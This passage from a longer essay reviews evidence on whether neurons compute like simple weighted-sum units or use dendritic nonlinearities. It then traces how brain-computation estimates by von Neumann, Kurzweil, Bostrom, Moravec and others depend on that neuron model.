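
y = f(a₁s(b₁) + a₂s(b₂) + … + aₘs(bₘ) − θ)

Here b₁ is the weighted sum of the inputs on branch 1, s is a sigmoid, a₁ is the strength of that branch's effect on the soma, and m is the number of branches. The formula describes a small network with one hidden layer. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* reports that Panayiota Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that predicting a pyramidal cell's output takes a network of at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the soma. They used a detailed simulation of a cell, so Polsky's slices supplied evidence from real tissue that the model had lacked.

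A point neuron cannot imitate such a cell, for the same reason it cannot imitate the two-branch cell with local inhibition. If the cell fires for inputs A and B on one branch or C and D on another, but not for A and C or for B and D, the two firing pairs have the same combined weight as the two silent pairs, so a point neuron cannot reach its threshold for both firing pairs and stay below it for both silent ones.

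In 2020, Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and their colleagues suggested that a single dendrite can compute exclusive-or. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* describes how they injected current into the dendrites of large neurons in slices of human cortex. They found brief calcium spikes that were largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as it increased. Such a dendrite could respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together.

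Researchers recorded the spikes, but the exclusive-or comes from a model that Poirazi and Athanasia Papoutsi built to reproduce them. Nobody has shown that such a dendrite receives two natural signals of suitable strength and that the rest of the brain uses the dendrite's output. Poirazi pointed out that two ordinary dendrites can compute exclusive-or together, and asked why a cell would need a more complicated way to do it.

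### How hard a neuron is to imitate

Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) also tested how large an artificial network has to be to reproduce one neuron. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, they trained networks to predict the output of a simulated layer 5 pyramidal cell, millisecond by millisecond, from its synaptic inputs. They needed a network of five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

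This result shows how hard it is to copy a simulation of a neuron, though it is often reported as a finding that a neuron *is* a deep network. The network had to reproduce the time course of every channel and the delays along every branch, as well as any logical operations. Some of its layers may therefore represent slow electrical processes that contribute nothing to solving a problem.

A later study turned difficulty of imitation into a score. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, trained a three-layer network of fixed size to imitate each of 24 neuron models. Their index is

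FCI = log₁₀[1000(1 − AUC)] / log₁₀[1000(1 − 0.9)]

The AUC, which measures how well the network predicts spikes, is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment with a spike than to one without. An AUC of 0.99 gives an index of 0.5, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1, so a higher index means the neuron is harder to imitate. The index supports the claim that models with certain shapes and synapses are harder for this particular network to copy. That claim is narrower than the conclusion Idan Segev, one of the study's leaders, draws in AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, that a human neuron is an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device.

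The June 2026 preprint *What can a neuron compute* addresses the question more directly by training a simulated cell to perform tasks. Its method, TwinProp, trains a deep network to imitate a detailed model of a rat's layer 5 cell, then backpropagates through this "twin" to adjust the strengths and locations of the cell's synapses. With the resulting synapses, the simulated cell classified images and sounds far better than a perceptron or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also computed exclusive-or and the parity of ten inputs. The cell performed much worse when its NMDA and voltage-dependent mechanisms were removed or its dendritic tree was collapsed.

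Parity is a good test because no single threshold unit can compute it, whereas eleven units can compute it for ten inputs. The first unit fires when at least one input is active, the second when at least two are, and so on up to the tenth. The eleventh sums their outputs with alternating weights of +1 and −1, and has a threshold of 1. If seven inputs are active, it receives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and fires. If eight are active, it receives 0 and does not fire.

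The preprint is probably the strongest evidence yet of what a pyramidal cell's dendrites could do. But an algorithm with complete information about the cell placed its synapses, and no known process in the brain places them that way. Bicknell and Häusser (2021) partly address this objection in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*. They derived a learning rule from cable theory and found that a simulated neuron could adjust its synaptic weights alone to learn computations that normally take a network. That makes the ability easier to acquire, though still only in simulation.

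### Neurons that add up their inputs

In other recordings, neurons behave much as the weighted sum predicts. In *Linear summation of excitatory inputs by CA1 pyramidal neurons* (1999), Sydney Cash and Rafael Yuste stimulated pairs of sites across the dendrites of hippocampal neurons in rat brain slices. Most pairs produced a response close to the sum of the two separate responses. Channels in the dendrites boosted the inputs by about as much as shunting and other effects reduced them, so the active dendrites made the sum more linear than it would otherwise have been.

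Cash and Yuste's result and Polsky's could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. The low end of a sigmoidal curve is nearly straight, so weak inputs add up linearly even on a branch that can spike, and so do inputs that are far apart. Oviedo and Reyes (2012), in *Integration of Subthreshold and Suprathreshold Excitatory Barrages along the Somatodendritic Axis*, found this kind of transition in layer 5 cells. They injected currents at the soma and at several places along the apical dendrite to mimic a stream of synaptic inputs. Small inputs that did not make the cell fire added up linearly, while larger ones together produced a response greater than the sum of their separate responses. Experimenters therefore cannot determine from a slice which rule applies in the brain without knowing how strong and how clustered natural inputs are.

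A synapse's distance from the soma may also matter less than you would expect from the cell's shape. In *Somatic EPSP amplitude is independent of synapse location in hippocampal pyramidal neurons* (2000), Jeffrey Magee and Erik Cook recorded from the dendrites and soma of CA1 cells at the same time. Synapses farther out produced larger local potentials, which roughly made up for the loss along the dendrite, so the potentials were about the same size at the soma wherever they had started. Magee and Cook attributed this mainly to stronger synapses, not to amplification along the dendrite.

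In the passive model's terms, k falls with distance while w rises, and their product hardly changes, so a modeller can give near and far synapses the same weight. But this equality holds for synapses that are active one at a time. The larger local potential at a distant synapse also brings its branch closer to the level at which neighbouring inputs begin to amplify one another, so the compensation could make interactions within the branch more likely.

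In *How Good Are Neuron Models?* (2009), Wulfram Gerstner and Richard Naud argued for simple models, drawing on contests in which modellers had to predict the spikes of real neurons. In the standard task, an experimenter injected a fluctuating current into a neuron, and the modellers fitted their models to part of the recording and predicted the rest. The judges counted predicted spikes that fell within a few milliseconds of real ones, after allowing for chance. If a neuron fires 10 times a second and the judges accept errors of up to 4 milliseconds either way, a spike placed at random has about an 8% chance of counting as correct. Integrate-and-fire models with adaptation or a threshold that rises after each spike did best, beating models with far more biological detail.

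Such contests are close to Brette's proposed test of whether a model predicts the neuron's spikes. They show that a point neuron can describe how the soma and axon turn current into spikes. They provide little evidence about dendrites, because experimenters usually injected the current into the soma, bypassing the branches where the disputed processing would take place.

### A simulated cell with lifelike input

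To include the dendrites, a modeller needs to know all of a cell's inputs. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) could not get this information from a living animal, so in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* they simulated a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell with more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses. They arranged the excitatory synapses in 13 groups whose members were active together and close together on the dendritic tree, which should favour dendritic spikes. They then adjusted the input until the dendrites' voltage resembled recordings from the visual cortex of living mice.

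They first showed that simple tests can mislead. They compared three versions of the cell that differed only in the ratio of NMDA to AMPA conductance at their synapses. When up to 40 neighbouring synapses became active one after another, as in a typical slice experiment, the three versions added up their inputs differently.

- With a ratio of 2, the response was larger than the sum.
- With a ratio of 1.25, it was close to the sum.
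- With a ratio of 0.67, it was smaller than the sum.

Under lifelike input, however, the voltages of the different versions rose and fell almost in step. Two other versions gave the same result in the simple test but very different results under lifelike input, because the NMDA receptors in one of them became less responsive after repeated use. These results weaken the inferences from Polsky's slices and from Cash and Yuste's slices to the living brain equally.

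Ujfalussy and colleagues next tried to predict the voltage at the soma with simpler models. The simplest gave each synapse a weight and a time course and added everything up in one place. It is a point neuron, though a more flexible one than the usual kind. Another version applied a single nonlinear function to the total, and more complex ones divided the tree into subunits, each with its own nonlinear function. The measure of success was the share of the variance that a model explained in data it had not seen:

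share explained = 1 − (variance of the errors / variance of the voltage)

| Simulated cell | One unit | Several units |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2/3 pyramidal cell | About 90% | 91.5% with 23 units |
| CA1 pyramidal cell | More than 90% | More than 95% with 5 units |
| Cerebellar granule cell | 95% | One unit was already the best model |

When Ujfalussy and colleagues varied the input to the layer 2/3 cell, linear models still explained at least 80% of the variance, and at least 90% whenever the dendrites behaved realistically. Extra layers of subunits added at most 2 percentage points.

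In these simulations, active channels made the effect of an excitatory input larger and longer-lasting than in a passive version of the same cell. A modeller can account for this change in a point neuron by adjusting its weights and time courses. On this evidence, a point neuron could be a suitable model even though dendrites are not passive.

Explaining 90% of the variance may be less impressive than it sounds. If the voltage has a standard deviation of 5 mV, the errors of a model that does so have a standard deviation of about 1.6 mV, which is larger than a typical synaptic potential. Most of the variance may also come from fluctuations that never cause a spike. Ujfalussy and colleagues report that extra subunits helped most in predicting large rises in voltage, which are most likely to make the cell fire. For the CA1 cell, going from 90% to 95% halves the unexplained variance.

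Their main test also left out one of the strongest known effects of dendrites. In layer 5 cells, a spike that travels back from the soma can combine with input to the outer dendrites and become a burst. This could not happen in the test because they had removed the soma's ability to spike, in order to study the voltage below threshold.

Later work by two members of the group supports a more complicated model of the cell. In *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel found that two separate models running side by side best described a simulated CA1 cell, with each input contributing to both. This differs from both a single point neuron and the standard two-layer model, in which each input contributes only through its own branch.

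### What dendrites do in living mice

By 2026, experimenters could image the voltage in several dendrites of one neuron in a living mouse, but their results do not all agree. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) studied layer 2/3 cells in the part of the cortex that responds to the whiskers. They filled the cells with a dye whose brightness depends on voltage and recorded from the soma and several apical branches at once.

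Voltages in the branches mostly rose and fell together. For branches more than 300 µm apart, the average correlation was 0.73 under anaesthesia and 0.50 in quiet, awake mice. Wong-Campos and colleagues estimated that, because of noise in the images, even two branches with identical voltages would have shown correlations of only 0.94 under anaesthesia and 0.85 in awake mice. Dividing the measured values by these limits gives about 0.78 and 0.59, so distant branches in awake mice shared much of their activity but far from all of it.

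In awake mice, Wong-Campos and colleagues found that single dendritic branches rarely spiked on their own. They saw about 3 brief local events a minute, compared with 77 action potentials that travelled back from the soma, and never saw a local event trigger a spike at the soma. A puff of air to the whiskers produced a long-lasting rise in voltage that spread broadly across the dendrites instead of staying in one branch. These results fit a model with one nonlinear function for the whole cell better than a model with a separate function for each branch.

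However, when Wong-Campos and colleagues used light to excite a single branch, the response stayed mostly in that branch. They concluded that the branches are usually active together because they receive similar inputs. A point neuron may therefore describe the cell well in quiet conditions but fail when the branches receive different inputs. The experiment did not cover the thin basal dendrites that Polsky and colleagues had studied.

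By contrast, Jason Moore and colleagues found in a 2017 experiment that dendritic spikes were several times more frequent than spikes at the soma in freely behaving animals (cited in the perspective article *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, by von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026). The difference could reflect the type of cell, the method or the animals' behaviour.

In *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (*Science*, July 2026), Attila Losonczy's group at UT Southwestern Medical Center imaged the dendrites and somas of place cells in area CA3 of the hippocampus while mice ran through virtual environments searching for drops of water. Place cells fire when the animal is in a particular location.

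*Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (UT Southwestern, 2026) reports that the dendrites generally matched the soma in a familiar environment. When the experimenters moved the reward, the soma adjusted quickly but some dendrites kept their earlier pattern. In a new environment, some dendrites changed first and the soma caught up after repeated exploration. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) adds that the dendrites far from the soma changed first in new environments, while those close to it adapted faster when only the reward moved.

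Earlier recordings from the visual cortex of living mice had already shown dendritic plateaus that sharpen a cell's response to lines of a particular orientation. Ujfalussy and colleagues used these recordings to tune their model. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power* therefore goes too far in presenting the new study as the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites compute independently. The study's advance is to follow dendrites and soma together while the animal learns.

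It is also unclear how strongly the finding counts against the point neuron. Two branches of a *passive* tree can also have different voltages if they receive different inputs. A new environment might change the inputs to the distant dendrites first, and the soma might follow once other inputs had changed or grown stronger. A weighted sum could describe every stage of this process. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told Mesa that CA3 neurons are so densely connected to one another that some of what looks like computation inside a dendrite could come from the surrounding network.

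The two imaging studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Activity in the dendrites and soma largely matched when a mouse was resting quietly or running through a familiar place, and diverged when it had something to learn.

### Whether a network needs dendrites that compute

Even if a pyramidal cell works like a small network under natural conditions, that would not show that a brain or a machine needs such cells, since a few threshold units can also compute exclusive-or or parity. The more closely a deep network of point neurons can imitate a cell with dendrites, the less the cell seems to offer beyond what simple units can do.

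Von Hünerbein and colleagues make this argument in their August 2026 article. They accept that dendrites take part in computation, but distinguish being useful from being necessary. They argue that the equivalence between a neuron and a deep network could even be evidence that computation doesn't require dendrites, because artificial networks already achieve the same thing with point neurons.

The argument is sound, but like McCulloch and Pitts's equivalence theorems, it sets no limit on the size of the network. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on little energy, so replacing each neuron with many could be impossible in practice. An animal could therefore still need its dendrites even if they are dispensable in principle. Poirazi suggested to Quanta Magazine that powerful single neurons might help the brain save energy.

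Von Hünerbein and colleagues propose that dendrites are necessary for learning instead. Backpropagation needs error signals at every synapse, and Crick objected that the brain had no apparent way to deliver them. A synapse on a point neuron has access to its own input and to a single voltage for the cell. That voltage cannot represent both the neuron's current output and what the output should have been at the same time, but a neuron with separate compartments can hold both.

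Their simplest example is a model that Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn published in 2014. Ordinary inputs arrive on a dendrite, while a teaching signal arrives at the soma. The rule for the dendrite's synapses is

change in w ∝ [φ(u) − φ(v*)] × r

Here r is the firing rate of the input, u is the voltage at the soma, and φ converts a voltage into a firing rate. The remaining term, v*, is the voltage that the dendrite alone would produce at the soma:

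v* = (gₗEₗ + g_d v) / (gₗ + g_d)

In this formula v is the dendrite's voltage, gₗ is the soma's leak conductance, Eₗ is its resting voltage, and g_d is the conductance that connects the two compartments.

For example, if voltages are measured from rest, so that Eₗ is 0, and the connection conducts four times as well as the leak, then a dendrite at 10 mV gives a v* of 8 mV. A teaching signal that pushes the soma to 11 mV makes the difference positive, and the active synapses grow stronger. They stop changing when the dendrite alone produces the voltage toward which the teaching signal pushes the soma. Rosenblatt's rule also compared a target with an output, but his trainer supplied the comparison from outside. In this model the cell makes the comparison itself, using voltages present near the synapse.

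A group of models called Burstprop applies the idea to networks with several layers, using the bursts that layer 5 cells produce. Input near the soma sets how often the cell fires, and input to the apical dendrite sets how often a spike becomes a burst. The axon can then carry two messages at once. In the original version, a synapse changes in proportion to

(B − P × S) × E

where S is the number of firing events (single spikes or bursts), B is the number that are bursts, P is the usual proportion of bursts, and E is a running average of the synapse's recent input. Suppose 20% of events are usually bursts. If 4 of 10 events are bursts, the first factor is 4 − 2 = 2 and the synapse grows stronger. If only 1 is a burst, the factor is −1 and it weakens.

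If this proposal is right, a point neuron might predict a trained cell's output very well and still fail to explain how the cell acquired its weights. The proposal would also help explain the mouse recordings, in which activity in the dendrites and soma differed mainly when the animal's surroundings or rewards changed. That connection is speculative, because the recordings did not show that the dendrites carried error signals.

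The claim of necessity goes beyond the evidence. Most of the models use firing rates, not spikes, and the versions of Burstprop with realistic spikes have handled only small tasks such as exclusive-or. Von Hünerbein and colleagues also describe other ways a cell could keep errors separate from its output. The concentration of calcium could represent the error, or the cell could use one phase of activity for teaching and another for normal operation, as some artificial networks do. They think no one has yet shown that these alternatives could train deep networks in real time. Their models need only a few compartments per neuron, so the argument does not explain why a pyramidal cell has dozens of branches.

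### The measurement that is missing

To find out what a neuron computes under natural conditions, experimenters would have to record its spikes and the place and time of most of its synaptic inputs while the animal behaves. Ujfalussy and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no such data existed. The mouse studies of 2026 come closer but still do not provide these data, because the dendritic voltage they measured combines a dendrite's inputs with its response to them.

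With such a recording, an analyst could fit both a point neuron and a model with separate branches, then compare how well they predict spikes in data not used to fit them. The point neuron should have a separate weight and time course for every synapse, as in the 2018 simulations, because a cruder version might predict worse only because it was too simple. The analyst could also refit the branch model after assigning the synapses to branches at random. If the true assignment predicts spikes no better than a random one, the location of a synapse adds nothing that weights and time courses cannot express. The recording would have to include new environments and strong sensory input, since the point neuron seems to do better in quiet periods.

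Experimenters could test the point neuron more directly if they could activate chosen synapses in an awake animal. Let A and B be two groups of synapses on one branch, and C and D two groups on another. The experimenters would activate the groups in pairs, repeatedly, during the animal's natural activity. Whatever its weights, a point neuron cannot respond more strongly to both same-branch pairs, A with B and C with D, than to both mixed pairs, A with C and B with D. If real neurons often do, the point-neuron model fails in the living brain as well as in the slice. If they rarely do, even with strong and clustered input, the dendritic abilities seen in slices and simulations probably contribute little to the spikes that other neurons receive.

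## Brain estimates made by counting neurons and synapses

One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count its parts and decide how much computation each part does. Von Neumann, who had used idealised neurons to describe the circuits of the EDVAC in 1945, counted neurons and treated each as a switch. Later authors mostly counted synapses and allowed a few operations for each signal that crosses one. Both methods are easy to justify if a neuron can be treated as a point, but harder if its dendrites do their own processing.

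### One neuron for one vacuum tube

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948, von Neumann estimated that the central nervous system has about ten billion neurons. The two largest vacuum-tube computers of the time had about 20,000 switching parts each, and he took 10,000 as a typical figure. By this count, the nervous system was at least a million times larger than any machine.

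He also compared a neuron with a vacuum tube. The tube took up about a billion times as much space and used about a billion times as much energy. It could switch a million times a second, whereas a neuron needed at least 1/200 of a second to respond and recover. This made the tube 5,000 times faster, but he lowered the figure to about 2,000 because the tubes in a computer are not always in use. After weighing the tube's speed against its size and energy use, he judged it to be about a million times less efficient than the neuron.

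Von Neumann told his audience that weak stimulation produces graded responses in a neuron and that a neuron, examined closely, is an analogue device. A vacuum tube is also analogue, but engineers call it an all-or-none part because it behaves like one in normal use, and he applied the same standard to neurons. He called this a "working hypothesis" and said he did not want to prejudge the question.

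His defence covers the neuron's output but not how the neuron combines its inputs. The two-branch cell from the first section also either fires or stays silent, but replacing it takes three threshold units. An all-or-none output therefore doesn't show that a single switch can replace a neuron.

### A warning about where synapses are

In *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), which was unfinished when he died in 1957, von Neumann estimated that a neuron takes about 15 milliseconds to recover fully, and he compared neurons with transistors as well as vacuum tubes. The artificial parts were 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster, but neurons were smaller and used less energy, each by a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹. He divided the neurons' advantage by the artificial parts' advantage and found that brain tissue could perform about 10,000 times as many actions as the same volume of machinery in the same time. He added that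 this division was not completely valid, because some steps need the results of earlier ones and so cannot run in parallel.

In the book, von Neumann also added a warning that was missing from his 1945 draft. He wrote that a combination of pulses might fire a neuron because of "the spatial relations of the synapses to which they arrive", and not only because of how many pulses arrive. The neuron's response might depend on whether the active synapses cover certain regions of the cell body or the dendrites, and on how those regions lie relative to one another. He stressed that nobody had established that a simple threshold governs a neuron, but he also thought it conceivable that such complexities play no useful role.

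He then reasoned that if some combinations of synapses fire a cell and others do not, the cell is "more than a single basic active organ", and the count should presumably be of synapses instead of cells. He expected this to raise the total by a factor of 10 to 100, from 10¹⁰ neurons to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² active parts.

Von Neumann recommended counting synapses partly because their arrangement on the cell might matter, but a count doesn't fully address that concern. It is the same wherever on the cell the synapses sit, and a point neuron with 100 inputs also has 100 synapses. The later estimates that count synapses leave out their arrangement.

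### The standard product

Most estimates of this kind multiply four numbers:

operations per second = N × S × r × c

Here N is the number of neurons, S is the number of synapses per neuron, r is the number of signals that cross each synapse per second, and c is the number of operations per signal.

In his magazine column *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1992) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each to get "about 100 trillion computations being performed at the same time". At 200 computations per second for each connection, the total is "20 million billion", or 2 × 10¹⁶, calculations per second. He gave no source for the 200, which is the same as the maximum firing rate implied by von Neumann's lecture.

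The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a similar calculation in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron, signals at an average of 100 per second, and "say, 5 bits" per signal. He gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations per second, although the exact product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

In their foreword to the second edition of von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* (2000), Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who work on neuroscience, started their estimate from the total number of synapses.

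| | Kurzweil, 1992 | Bostrom, 1998 | Churchlands, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | Not used |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 5,000 | Not used |
| Total synapses | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Signals per synapse per second | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Operations per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁶ |

The point neuron enters through c. Each signal costs the same small number of operations, whatever the neighbouring synapses are doing and wherever on the cell it arrives. The formula also has no term for work that the cell does after the signals arrive. A fuller version would be

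operations per second = N × (S × r × c + d)

where d is the cost per second of everything else in one neuron. For an integrate-and-fire neuron, d is tiny. Updating the voltage and checking the threshold takes perhaps five operations, or 5,000 a second if the computer does this every millisecond. Bostrom's figures give 2.5 million operations per second for the synapses of one neuron, so ignoring d makes a difference of only 0.2%. For a neuron with active dendrites, d could be much larger. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy keeps these costs apart, with one heading for operations per spike through a synapse and another for dendritic computation.

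Bostrom's value for c also counts five bits as five operations, although bits measure information. Five bits are enough to distinguish 32 levels of strength. In a point neuron with all-or-none inputs, each signal requires only one operation, adding the synapse's weight to the total. With one operation per signal, his product would be 5 × 10¹⁶.

### How firm the other factors are

The round numbers used for the other three factors are less certain than they look. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and their colleagues estimated that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 69 billion of them in the cerebellum. Most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which typically receive only about four excitatory inputs. At that rate, all 69 billion would receive fewer than 3 × 10¹¹ excitatory synapses. In 2003 Bente Pakkenberg and her colleagues estimated that the neocortex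 alone has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Bostrom's figure of 5 × 10¹⁴ for the whole brain looks high, because few of the neurons he counted have close to 5,000 synapses.

Bostrom's rate of 100 signals per second is probably much too high as an average. The layer 2/3 cells that Wong-Campos and colleagues imaged in awake mice fired only about 1.3 times a second. Multiplying that rate by 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses and Bostrom's five operations per signal gives about 10¹⁵ operations per second, some 250 times lower than his estimate. One cell type in a resting mouse can't establish the average for a human brain, but the example shows how widely the formula's results can vary even before dendrites are considered.

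Bostrom expected his figure to be too high. He wrote that the true value "cannot be much higher than this, but it might be much lower", partly because the brain seems to be very redundant. In a note, he acknowledged that whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs. Simulating the brain in steps of 1 millisecond instead of 10 would raise the estimate tenfold, but he left it unchanged because his other values already seemed too high.

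Bostrom was less confident the following year, when he repeated the calculation in *Re: Volume of Human-Equivalent Intelligence* (1999), a message to the Extropians mailing list. He suggested that much of the brain's computing power might lie in interactions within the dendritic trees, where signals could be multiplied as well as added. The calculation neglects these interactions, he wrote, so it might underestimate the brain's computing power. Von Neumann's warning implies the same objection, which Bostrom applied to the synapse count.

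### Moravec's route through the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec avoided counting neurons or synapses by starting from a task that computers could already do. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) describes the retina as detecting edges and motion at a million points, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer could do the retina's work with

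10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by about 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and arrived at 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's calculation does not depend on how a neuron works. If dendrites in the retina do useful processing, its results are already part of the output that the program has to match. Moravec did assume that the program does everything important that the retina does, and that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work for its size as the retina does.

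Moravec's choice to scale by size has a large effect on his estimate. Bostrom's 1998 paper describes the method as finding the computing power of one neuron and multiplying by the number of neurons. Moravec's retina has about 100 million neurons, so it needs only 10 instructions per neuron per second. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 10¹² instructions per second, a hundredth of his result. Neurons are packed more densely in the retina than in the brain as a whole, so scaling by size assigns more computation to an average brain neuron. That may be reasonable, since a cell with a larger dendritic tree could do more, but the retinal measurement doesn't show that it does.

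Bostrom thought the retina was a fair sample. He saw no reason for it to be more redundant than the cortex and, if anything, expected it to be less so, because evolution has probably optimised a simple task like edge detection more thoroughly. In a 2005 postscript, he reported that the same method applied to early auditory processing also gave 10¹⁴. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates come from early stages of sensory processing, which engineers understand well enough to imitate. Nobody can yet make the same comparison for the parts of the cortex where pyramidal cells produce dendritic spikes.

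### Estimates that rise with biological detail

Simulating neurons requires choosing a level of detail. Bostrom's 2005 postscript discusses the Blue Brain project, which the Swiss institute EPFL and IBM had just launched. Its researchers intended to simulate 10,000 cortical neurons in real time, with realistic shapes and active ion channels, on a computer capable of 22.8 trillion FLOP/s. That allows about 2.3 billion operations per second for each neuron, roughly 900 times the per-neuron figure in Bostrom's 1998 estimate.

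He gave a figure of about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for a whole brain at this level of detail. This matches the project's numbers only if the brain has 10¹⁰ neurons. With the 10¹¹ neurons he used in 1998, it would be about 2 × 10²⁰.

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom extended this approach in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a report on what it would take to copy a particular brain into a computer. They set out a series of levels of increasing biological detail and estimated the computing power needed to run each in real time. They did not claim to know which level is necessary, but most participants in the workshop behind the report expected it to be among the three in the table below.

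| Estimate | How it treats the neuron | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Measures a task, so needs no neuron model | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | One calculation per connection, nothing for dendrites | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Five operations per signal, nothing for dendrites | 10¹⁷ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: spiking network | Firing properties and changing synapses | 10¹⁸ |
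| Bostrom, 2005: Blue Brain detail | Branching cells with active channels | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, currents and voltages across the membrane | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: metabolism | Adds the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell | 10²⁵ |

Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the brain's job, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to reproduce its mechanisms. How much computation a mechanism takes to simulate is not evidence that intelligence depends on it. Simulating the full physics of a vacuum tube would also take an enormous number of operations, even if the tube only switches between 0 and 1. Dettmers (2015) went further and questioned whether brain simulations are reliable evidence for predicting artificial intelligence at all.

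The choice of level nevertheless directly affected forecasts. In 1998 Bostrom assumed that computing speed doubles every 12 to 18 months. At that pace, each tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by 3.3 to 5 years. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. A requirement of 10²² would have added another 17 to 25 years to the later dates. By contrast, rounding 2.5 × 10¹⁷ down to 10¹⁷ brought those dates forward by at most two years.

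Bostrom noted in 2005 that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower threshold of 10¹⁴, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. This does not refute Moravec's estimate, which concerned hardware, because a sufficiently fast computer still needs the right program.

### Who relies on a model of the neuron

Some authors who used the product also said what they thought a neuron does. In his 1992 column, Kurzweil described neural networks as systems in which each neuron "simplifies thousands of inputs into a single judgment". In his foreword to the third edition of *The Computer & the Brain* (2012), he credited von Neumann with describing the neuron's calculation as a weighted sum with a threshold. He noted that later models are more sophisticated, but did not mention that von Neumann had doubted whether a threshold was enough.

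In 1998 Bostrom wrote that nobody knew how much of a neuron's detail a simulation has to preserve, but he thought it a good bet that one could replace neurons with "simple standardized elements" and still have an intelligent network. He also expected that researchers who understood the brain well enough to simulate it neuron by neuron could soon replace groups of 1,000 neurons with something that needed less computation. He therefore treated the product as an upper limit for a brain built from simple units, not as a measurement of what biological neurons do.

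The Churchlands stated the model most explicitly and gave the clearest warning about it. In their foreword, they treated each synapse as multiplying a signal and each neuron as adding up the results. But they cautioned that networks of "tiny summators" show little of the variety of real neurons, and that a neuron can combine its inputs in more than one way. They did not adjust their figure of 10¹⁶ to allow for this.

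Others used the arithmetic without committing to a neuron model. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil took 20 million billion calculations per second as the speed of the human brain and predicted that a thousand dollars would buy that speed in about twenty years. By then the number had become a target for hardware, and Kurzweil does not mention in that passage that it depends on counting one calculation per connection.

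*Brain performance in TEPS*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, leaves out the troublesome factor c and estimates only N × S × r. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer can pass information across the links of a large network. The estimate treats neurons as the points of such a network and synapses as its links, and counts the signals that cross those links each second. Because this measures communication, it requires no assumption about how a neuron combines signals, but it also cannot show how much computation the neuron does with them.

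In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle used the brain's energy consumption to estimate an upper limit on its signalling. In an axon with an insulating sheath, the impulse jumps between gaps about a millimetre apart, and he calculated that each jump uses at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. A brain that runs on 10 watts can therefore make at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second. To convert jumps into synaptic signals, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses, which he inferred from the time people take to recognise an image. This step is weak, because an axon can branch and contact many cells within a millimetre. The energy calculation can limit the number of signals, but it can't be used to work out how many operations each signal is equivalent to.

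### One synapse for one parameter

Estimators have compared storage in the same way. They use the number of synapses as a measure of how much a brain can learn, and they treat each synapse as equivalent to one parameter of an artificial network.

Von Neumann had estimated the brain's memory without counting synapses. In *The Computer & the Brain*, he assumed that each of 10¹⁰ neurons takes in 14 bits per second and that the brain forgets nothing in 60 years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds. The total is 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, which would be 2.8 million bits per synapse if the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses. Kurzweil objected in his foreword that people remember only a tiny fraction of their experiences. Von Neumann left open where memories might reside, and mentioned changing thresholds, changing connections, loops of active neurons and even genes.

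By 1992 Kurzweil had estimated the brain's memory at 10¹⁴ analogue values stored at the synapses, one for each connection in his speed calculation. He predicted that a personal neural computer would match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019. Bostrom suggested one byte per synapse as a reasonable estimate, which gives 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes for his larger synapse count.

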